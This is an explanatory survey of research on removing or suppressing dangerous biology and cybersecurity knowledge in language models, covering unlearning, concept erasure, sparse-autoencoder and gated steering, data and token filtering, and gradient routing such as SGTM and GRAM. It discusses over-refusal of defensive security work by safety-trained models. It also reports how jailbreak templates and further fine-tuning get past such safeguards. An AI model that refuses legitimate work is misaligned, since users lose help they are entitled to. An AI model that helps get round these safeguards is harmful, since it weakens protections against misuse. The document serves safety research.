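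Much of the difference in results may come from where each method edits the network. RepSelect changes the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold most of a model's factual knowledge. OBU changes the output of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and only in the last quarter of the network. This could explain why OBU changed refusals more than facts. The studies also used different models, data and limits on damage, and neither compared its method with the other. Ronchetti did not test NPO or RMU.

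Neither study measured whether a model still answers specialised harmless questions correctly. For general knowledge, both report only the overall MMLU score, which can hide the loss of a single subject. In the closest test in *RepSelect*, the model continued 57 ordinary passages of biology text and was scored on how many words of the real continuation it reproduced. The score fell from 31.3% to 30.8%, but every other method, including RMU, also stayed within 0.6 points of the original, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of related knowledge.

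## Intervening on activations while the model runs

RepSelect and OBU change a model's weights once, before anyone uses it. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and change the activations each time the model processes an input. A small added program reads the activations at a chosen layer, alters them and passes them to the next layer.

Such a program can act on only some inputs, whereas an edited weight affects every input that depends on it. The developer can also switch it off for particular users, such as a vetted vaccine laboratory. However, these interventions suppress an ability while leaving the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so, like classifiers, they protect only models that the developer runs.

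### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure is meant to make one property of a text unreadable from the activations while preserving everything else. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method, least-squares concept erasure. The method works against linear classifiers, which make predictions by multiplying each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. After erasure, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activations.

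The method rests on a theorem. A linear classifier gains nothing from the activations if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. To hide whether a passage is about pathogens, LEACE therefore has to give passages about pathogens the same average as all other passages. Many transformations would do this, and LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

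r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation over all passages. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of deleting a concept by steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed direction, is a special case of LEACE.

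Such a small change can leave other information almost intact. LEACE was used to erase gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could then predict a person's gender no better than by guessing, but accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The damage is much greater when the model relies on the erased concept. The team also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Even the smallest change to the activations that erases a concept can therefore cause a large loss of skill.

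Later layers of a network are not linear, so they may still be able to recover the concept after LEACE is applied. LEACE's guarantee also holds only on average over all the text, not within each topic. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for hazardous virology and −1 for harmless virology, but −1 for hazardous cybersecurity and +1 for harmless cybersecurity. If the four groups are the same size, hazardous and harmless text both average 0, so LEACE leaves this number alone. A classifier applied only to virology text could still use it to separate hazardous from harmless text perfectly.

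Even if erasure perfectly removes the distinction between hazardous and harmless passages, the model may still retain the information in the hazardous ones. The LEACE team called for experiments on much narrower concepts than parts of speech, with tests of how the model behaves afterwards.

### Suppressing features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands:

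h ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ, and b is a constant. On any given token, most features have zero strength. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. To suppress a topic, they choose features that are active on the forget set and change their strengths while the model runs.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on the WMDP biology questions with two small Gemma models from Google. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 for the first model.

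In one test, researchers suppressed a single feature while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. When they set it to about −20, the model instead gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. Scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

However, the feature responded to text about evolution, natural selection, mutations and adaptation in general, not specifically to hazardous content. Vaccine researchers need these concepts to follow how a virus changes. The test for side effects covered American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so it could not show whether the model had become worse at harmless biology.

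Farrell and colleagues then suppressed 10 to 50 features at once in the second model. They chose features that were rarely active on Wikipedia text and often active on papers related to biological weapons. This could lower the WMDP score about as far as RMU did, but it reduced accuracy on the unrelated multiple-choice questions more. It seemed to add less prediction error on ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to improve considerably.

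In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which intervenes only on some requests. DSG calculates the share of a request's tokens that activate at least one of the chosen features. If the share is above a threshold, DSG sets all the chosen features to a large negative value throughout the request. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of passages in the retain set, which came from Wikipedia, would exceed it.

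The table gives their results on the second Gemma model. The original model scores 100% because they also kept only the questions it answered correctly in every order.

| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% |
| Farrell and colleagues' method | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Conditional suppression clearly worked better than suppressing a feature at every token where it was active. But the MMLU subjects were again history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology for the cybersecurity experiment, so each experiment left out the subject closest to its target.

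SAEs may also have difficulty finding features narrow enough for the job. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, report that features from standard SAEs damaged retained knowledge almost as much as the target when the target was a single invented author. They trace part of the problem to the way SAEs learn. Under simplifying assumptions, the reconstruction error that training reduces is:

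error = Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Eⱼ is the energy of concept j, the average squared length of its contribution to the activations, and Cⱼ is the fraction of that energy the SAE captures. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in the forget set after that background was removed. At that ratio, capturing an extra 1% of the background reduces the error more than three times as much as capturing the whole target. Training to reduce this error therefore does little to make an SAE learn a separate feature for a narrow topic.

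Zehavi and colleagues changed SAE training to favour features that stay active across many rewordings of the target and activate only weakly on the retain set. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, this worked substantially better than a standard SAE and about as well as RMU. However, pathogen enhancement is connected to much more other knowledge than an invented author is.

### What individual neurons represent

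Researchers turned to SAEs partly because single neurons, the units inside a network's feed-forward layers, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If they did, switching off a neuron involved in pathogen research might also damage the model's knowledge of, say, medieval poetry. Several 2026 studies suggest that this mixing is less common than researchers had thought.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

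In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, so a developer may not need a second network to find places to intervene.

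*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have one function or one dominant function, although some mix several. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

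These findings are encouraging for sparing subjects unrelated to the target. They are much weaker evidence about adjacent knowledge, because a neuron with one main function can still serve both a dangerous skill and a useful one. Cammarata says that the main function often comes with minor related ones, and that in image models with less capacity, neurons cover broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A neuron that represents viral mutation in general would have one coherent function but still be useful for both vaccine design and pathogen enhancement.

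Even a neuron with a very narrow function can contribute to unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap describe one in Llama-3.1-8B that helps produce the word "John" both in the name of a password cracker, John the Ripper, and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Suppressing it to remove knowledge of the tool could also affect the answer about the Gospel. Usually, though, they had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented related concepts. Removing a hazardous fact this way would therefore interfere with many related concepts.

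### Gated activation redirection

A gate decides whether to intervene by checking how closely an input resembles the forget set. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, developed a version called GUARD-IT that needs no training. The developer first sorts the forget set into clusters of similar documents and records the model's average activation for each cluster, along with its average for the retain set. When a request arrives, GUARD-IT takes these steps:

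1. A small separate language model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its topic.
2. GUARD-IT compares these numbers with the centre of each cluster. If none is similar enough, the main model runs unchanged.
3. If one or more clusters match, GUARD-IT averages their recorded activations and removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain set's average.
4. It subtracts a scaled version of the result from the main model's activation, then restores the activation to its original length.

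If p is the average for the matching clusters and r is the average for the retain set, step 3 calculates:

v = p − (p · r ÷ ‖r‖²)r

For example, if p is (3, 4) and r is (2, 0), then v is (0, 4). Subtracting v leaves the first number unchanged because the retain set uses it. This protects only one direction, the retain set's average, whereas OBU protects a whole subspace. Harmless text on a closely related subject may depend on directions the average does not reflect.

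Step 4 changes the activation h to:

h′ = (h − αu) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h − αu‖

Here u is v rescaled to the typical length of the model's activations, and α sets the strength. Restoring the length avoids disturbing later layers, whereas RMU disturbs them on purpose.

Turani and colleagues tested the gate on TOFU using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. When they applied one fixed direction to every input, the model's score for general usefulness fell to zero. With the gate, the score stayed within 0.01 of the original. They also tested a version that kept the gate but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. Its forgetting score was only 0.13, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT, because the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which the instruction hardly changed.

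Leaving the weights unchanged also makes the effect robust to compression, because there are no small weight changes for rounding to erase. But a request that does not trigger the gate is answered by the full original model. When Turani and colleagues wrapped forget-set questions in known jailbreak templates, the share that triggered the gate fell from 86% to 74%. About 1% of unrelated inputs triggered it.

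In a test of removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Both results are slightly better than the 28.20% and 57.50% reported for RMU in the same paper.

The MMLU score cannot show whether the model kept its benign security skills, because only one of the 57 subjects is computer security. If a model's score on that subject fell from 65% to the 25% expected from guessing, an evenly weighted average would drop by 0.7 points. Most MMLU questions are about subjects such as history and law, which should not trigger a gate for cybersecurity, so the unmodified model answers them. The score mainly shows that the gate stays closed on unrelated subjects.

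A better test would use ordinary questions about patching software and analysing attacks, and measure how often the gate opens and whether the answers are still correct. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD-IT assumes the forget set and retain set are separable. That assumption is probably weakest for the questions security engineers ask.

### Conditional steering and over-refusal

Steering can also make a model refuse rather than forget. The developer compares activations from refusals and from helpful answers, finds a direction that separates them, and adds it to the activations while the model runs. As a control, *PatchBench* (2026) uses a version that steers on every input. This version produces high refusal rates on harmful requests but noticeably worsens performance on harmless ones.

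Newer methods are designed to affect only harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several of them. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) checks whether the activations match a harmful pattern before it steers, and AdaSteer varies the steering strength with the input. AlphaSteer learns a change that should have no effect on harmless activations, which is close to the idea behind OBU. ALTSTEER itself steers the model towards a constructive alternative as well as a refusal.

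*GAPS* (2026) changes only the neurons whose current activations look more like the unwanted behaviour than the wanted one, whereas ordinary steering changes every neuron, even when it is conditional. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) adds a direction associated with harmfulness when a classifier judges a prompt harmful, and removes that direction when the classifier judges the prompt harmless. Removing the direction might prevent some needless refusals, but if the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, the model also loses the signal that might have led it to refuse.

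Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures it as the percentage of prompts a model declines from a set of 250 that are harmless but written to look harmful. It cites work by Campbell and colleagues showing that models trained for safety are prone to over-refuse, especially on system hardening (making computers harder to attack) and malware analysis. Both are core defensive tasks that involve the vocabulary of attacks. A low over-refusal rate on general prompts therefore would not show that a model using a conditional method still helps security engineers with these tasks.

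### Requests that differ only in purpose

Conditional methods depend on a detectable difference between harmful and harmless requests. GUARD-IT detects topic, using a small language model that Turani and colleagues chose because it places texts on the same topic close together regardless of wording. This makes the gate less sensitive to paraphrasing, but an engineer and an intruder who ask about the same vulnerability are therefore likely to get the same treatment.

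DSG has a similar difficulty. Muhamed and colleagues prove that its threshold catches the largest possible share of forget-set requests for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that a request is never less likely to belong to the forget set when a higher share of its tokens activate the chosen features. But if harmful and benign requests activate those features equally often, a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful requests will also catch 90% of the benign ones. Muhamed and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate on Wikipedia text, but questions from vaccine researchers could trigger DSG far more often.

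A gate that reads the main model's activations has more information to use, because activations depend on the whole conversation and not just the topic of the latest message. If users' words reveal their intent, the gate could distinguish someone who wants to repair a flaw from someone who wants to exploit it. It can use selected neurons in the model as detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that such neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

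Such a gate would still detect what people write, and anyone can claim to be a security engineer. Like a weight edit, it cannot distinguish an engineer from an intruder if their conversations are identical. Distinguishing them would require outside information, such as a verified identity.

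## Keeping dangerous knowledge separate during training

Unlearning and steering both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead act during pretraining, either by leaving the material out of the training data or by confining what the model learns from it to weights that can be deleted later. Both pretraining methods need labels that mark which text is dangerous, so which useful skills they spare depends largely on how precise the labels are.

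### Filtering documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used all the data for some models and left out text related to biological threats for others. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for technical terms on a list, which a language model compiled from the WMDP biology forget set. More than 90% of documents pass this check.
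2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, reviews the rest and puts back the ones that look harmless.

The strong version of the filter used only the word search. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from the final phase, which included more specialised text. The weak version added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

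On a fill-in-the-blank version of the WMDP biology questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of unrelated skills on three tests of language and common sense or on MMLU questions from outside biology. These tests don't measure how much harmless biology the models lost. The team deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the study's classifier finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Much of the harmless material it flags is probably biology.

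The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations when they resemble the target knowledge.

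Training for 10,000 steps takes little computing in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost less than $100 if suitable text is available. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that the text would be the greater obstacle. Even the WMDP material was expensive to produce, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

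Filtering also does little when the missing information is in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web might find what its training data lacked. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the supplied abstracts to answer well, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text. In the vaccine case, filtering's failure to block supplied information is partly an advantage, because a researcher who provides the relevant papers can still get help with them.

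The team suspects that filtering works on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of documents. Filtering seems much less reliable for preventing general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Results may also vary between implementations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

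### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. An article about genetically modified crops may mention vaccines in a single passage, and discarding the article also removes all its information about crops. Keeping it leaves the vaccine passage in the training data, and models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

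Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. The models were too small to have dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology. They compared two ways of handling a medical token. With loss masking, the model reads the token but does not learn to predict it. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

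The researchers labelled the tokens using 600 features related to medicine that they found in a sparse autoencoder. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, to capture a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the full dataset. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security.

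In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering harmed the models' prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did.

The difference between token removal and document filtering was much larger for medical knowledge in models with 1.8 billion parameters. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew from 61 million parameters upward.

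The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining. A relearning test on models of the same size measured how hard it was to teach them medicine later. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained with token removal needed about 13 times as much text as one unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much as the RMU model, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

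After token filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One of these models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models' scores fell slightly on biology, the field closest to medicine, but not on other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

Finer filtering also made the models easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse health questions but answer other requests. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one did, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. However, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

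These methods depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text and training a larger model, but this made performance worse on everything. Rathi and Radford also call filtering a "blunt instrument", because their classifier looks for text about medicine, whereas a developer would ideally remove only the text that improves the dangerous skill.

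### Gradient routing and SGTM

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. Gradient routing is designed to tolerate such mistakes. The developer trains the model on all the text but controls which weights learn from which parts of it. The talk *Gradient Routing* uses trees as an example. When the model trains on words such as "tree" and "forest", the developer sets the gradients to zero in most of a layer, so that knowledge of trees collects in the few weights that can still change.

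Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the version that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the subject to be removed. In the main experiment, where the subject was biology, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

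| Text | Weights that process it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, SGTM uses the whole network to make the prediction but sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change. For text labelled as another subject, it temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Because the rest of the network was trained in this state, the model should lose little besides its knowledge of biology.

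Unlabelled biology text can change any weight, but most of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. Training on labelled text first stores some biology knowledge in the reserved weights, and the network then relies on them to predict other biology text. The gradients from that text are therefore strongest in the reserved weights, which become even more specialised. When the researchers measured gradients with all masking switched off, text from the target subject mainly updated the reserved weights.

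They measured how much knowledge survives deletion by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have missed the unlabelled text, so the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. The surviving share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

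In the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles classified as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and the environment. SGTM reduced the model's performance in biology more than either filter did. It reduced performance in the three related subjects more than the weak filter did, but less than the strict one.

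Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at adjacent subjects, although it removed no articles on them. Biology articles evidently help a model learn medicine and chemistry, so removing biology knowledge by any method is likely to affect those subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM handles this tradeoff best, because whenever an SGTM model and another model were equally good at the adjacent subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology.

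SGTM also slightly reduced general performance, by about as much as training with 5% less compute. Filtering slightly improved it, because the model trained on other articles in place of the ones removed.

In a relearning test, the model unlearned with RMU returned to ordinary performance on biology after 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models took 350. The SGTM model may have taken slightly longer than the weakly filtered one partly because its general performance was slightly worse. When the researchers compared the SGTM model with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

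SGTM has to run during pretraining to work well. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule to a model that had already learned the target subject. The rule kept new material out of the original weights but did not affect the knowledge already there, much of which remained. Moving more of that knowledge into removable parts required two further mechanisms.

### GRAM

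SGTM reserves one part of the network for one subject. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). They add a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each dual-use domain. If h is the input to a layer, the output is:

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

The core is the ordinary feed-forward layer, which is always on. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

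When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but GRAM freezes the shared weights some of the time, and in the main experiment it froze them for half of the virology batches. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights always learn, and GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that general performance does not depend on which modules are present.

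Freezing the shared weights more often separates knowledge better but lowers the model's quality. Roland and colleagues varied the amount of freezing in a small model, measuring performance on a scale where 1 matches an ordinary model. When the shared weights were always frozen during training on the special domains, the model scored 0.90 on general text, 0.88 on domains whose modules were on and 0.69 on domains whose modules were off. With no freezing, the scores rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also kept more of the ability the developer wants to remove.

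After training, the developer can delete any module or switch it off, so one training run with four modules covers all 16 on-off combinations. The developer can also turn a module partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's contribution from zero to full strength, performance on its domain rose steadily and performance on general text stayed the same.

### The compute ratio

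The scores above are compute ratios. Prediction error falls more and more slowly as training continues, so the same difference in error can represent a little training or a great deal. The compute ratio converts error into training time:

compute ratio = steps for the baseline to reach the tested model's error ÷ steps for the baseline to reach its own final error

The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data, and both errors are measured on the same domain. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training, its ratio is 0.6.

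To calculate it, Roland and colleagues record the baseline's error about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

L is the error after s steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any error:

s = (A ÷ L)^(1/α) − s₀

The curve extends beyond the end of the run, so a model that outperforms the baseline gets a ratio above 1. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything else. In practice, it never reaches 0, because a model that has learned English from other text can predict many of the words in a virology paper.

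These compute ratios are not directly comparable to the 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering. They come from comparing a model with earlier stages of a single training run, while Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with unfiltered models of many sizes.

### Experiments with GRAM

Roland and colleagues first trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four of the topics each had a module, and the rest served as general text. When the model continued a story about a strange whirring noise, it introduced a glowing alien if the module for alien encounters was on, and wrote about tiny robots working in the fields if it was off.

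They compared GRAM with five other methods, including filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt. For filtering, they trained a separate model for each configuration. For LoRA, they trained a model on the general stories and froze it, then trained an adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, on each special topic. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, trains a finished model to make its predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The table gives the average compute ratios for GRAM and these three.

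| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering. Of the methods in the table, LoRA scored lowest on the removed topics, but it was also clearly worse at general stories, which probably explains some of the difference. MaxEnt removed the least and lost nearly all its effect in the relearning test. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics to 20, kept and removed topics stayed clearly separate, but removal became slightly less effective.

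The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and real text. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens from web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four special domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering's results on general text, kept domains and removed domains. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five configurations tested, while GRAM and LoRA each used the computing power of one run. In sample sentences, deleting a GRAM module raised the prediction error on specialised words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, but hardly affected ordinary ones.

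LoRA did worse when the developer needed several domains at once. Switching on all four adapters lowered performance in every domain, whereas GRAM's virology performance was the same with one module on or all four. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better. The difference would matter to a laboratory that needed both virology and specialised code.

GRAM, LoRA and filtering all held up well in the relearning test, but the test used only about half a million tokens per domain, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that training on more text would restore part of the lost ability, even in filtered models.

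For the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA performed similarly to filtering at every size. On removed domains, all three methods fell further behind the baseline as models grew, and the relearning test restored less. They suggest that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which any text can teach, while larger models gain more from specialised text and so lose more when a developer withholds it.

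The results for the largest models are less certain, because the researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. They also changed a detail of the training procedure at 5 billion, which made GRAM unusually good at virology.

### Training with missing labels

In all three experiments, every piece of text had a correct label. Real training data isn't labelled so completely or accurately, so Roland and colleagues removed half the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on every module for the unlabelled text and let the whole network learn from it.

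GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage on the removed domains to absorption, as in SGTM, but have not confirmed this directly.

This is the best argument for GRAM over filtering, which otherwise performs about as well and is much simpler. But the researchers removed the labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the unlabelled half. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of documents, such as those with unusual vocabulary or dangerous details buried in a harmless discussion. A module may absorb less text of that kind if it never trains on labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as a question for future research.

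### Larger and more capable models

The GRAM results all measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction error is usually a good guide to practical ability, but nobody has tested whether a GRAM model without its virology module fails at hazardous laboratory tasks, or whether it can still help design a vaccine. Later fine-tuning such a model to follow instructions could strengthen or weaken the separation, and nobody has tested this either.

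Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but it did so later in training, to remove unwanted behaviour, so it provides no evidence about whether large models can keep subjects apart during pretraining.

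The improvement with scale is also relative. Without its cybersecurity module, a large model falls further behind an ordinary model of the same size than a small model does, but it is still better at cybersecurity than the small model without its module. A large enough model could therefore exceed a fixed level of danger, such as the knowledge needed to carry out a particular attack, even with the module deleted.

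Larger models may also learn more from the text that filters miss. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become less effective beyond some model size, if models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples.

A reader of the GRAM post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the method would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or continue learning after release. The reply, posted with the article by Roland and colleagues, was that it would, because a model that has to read large amounts of virology before it can help an attacker needs more computing power than one that already knows the subject, and a developer who runs the model can monitor what it reads. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that if a model has to derive the missing knowledge step by step, a classifier has much more text in which to detect the attempt.

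Both replies assume the developer can see how people use the model. For an open-weight model, nobody monitors the prompts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to find or derive the missing knowledge.

### Who draws the line between domains

The researchers in each of these studies chose what to remove, mostly by topic. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's automatic classification of its articles. Rathi and Radford used a language model to identify which features were medical. Roland and colleagues labeled whole collections of papers. They counted as cybersecurity every paper they took from the arXiv preprint server's sections on cryptography and security, computer networks, and operating systems.

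Papers on detecting intruders and managing ordinary network traffic therefore went into the same module as papers on breaking in. Deleting the module removes what the model learned from all of them. The virology module has the same problem, because virology papers include the research that vaccine developers rely on. The high scores on kept domains show that GRAM can separate virology from nuclear physics, but not that it can separate vaccine design from pathogen enhancement. A developer can leave the module on for trusted users, but everyone else loses the benign uses of the subject too.

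A developer could in principle label text more narrowly, giving pathogen enhancement its own module and leaving the rest of virology in the core. None of these experiments tried this. Pathogen enhancement shares much more with the rest of virology than virology does with nuclear physics, and a narrower domain provides less text for a module to learn from. Experts would also have to label the text.

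Maiwald and colleagues tested how the choice of line affects protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences. They defined six nested groups of proteins. The widest contained all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, and the narrower groups included proteins from viruses that infect humans, then from pathogens of particular concern, then from influenza A alone. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded one of the four widest groups.

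Filtering out viral proteins left the models' skill with non-viral proteins largely intact. One test measured the correlation between a model's predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

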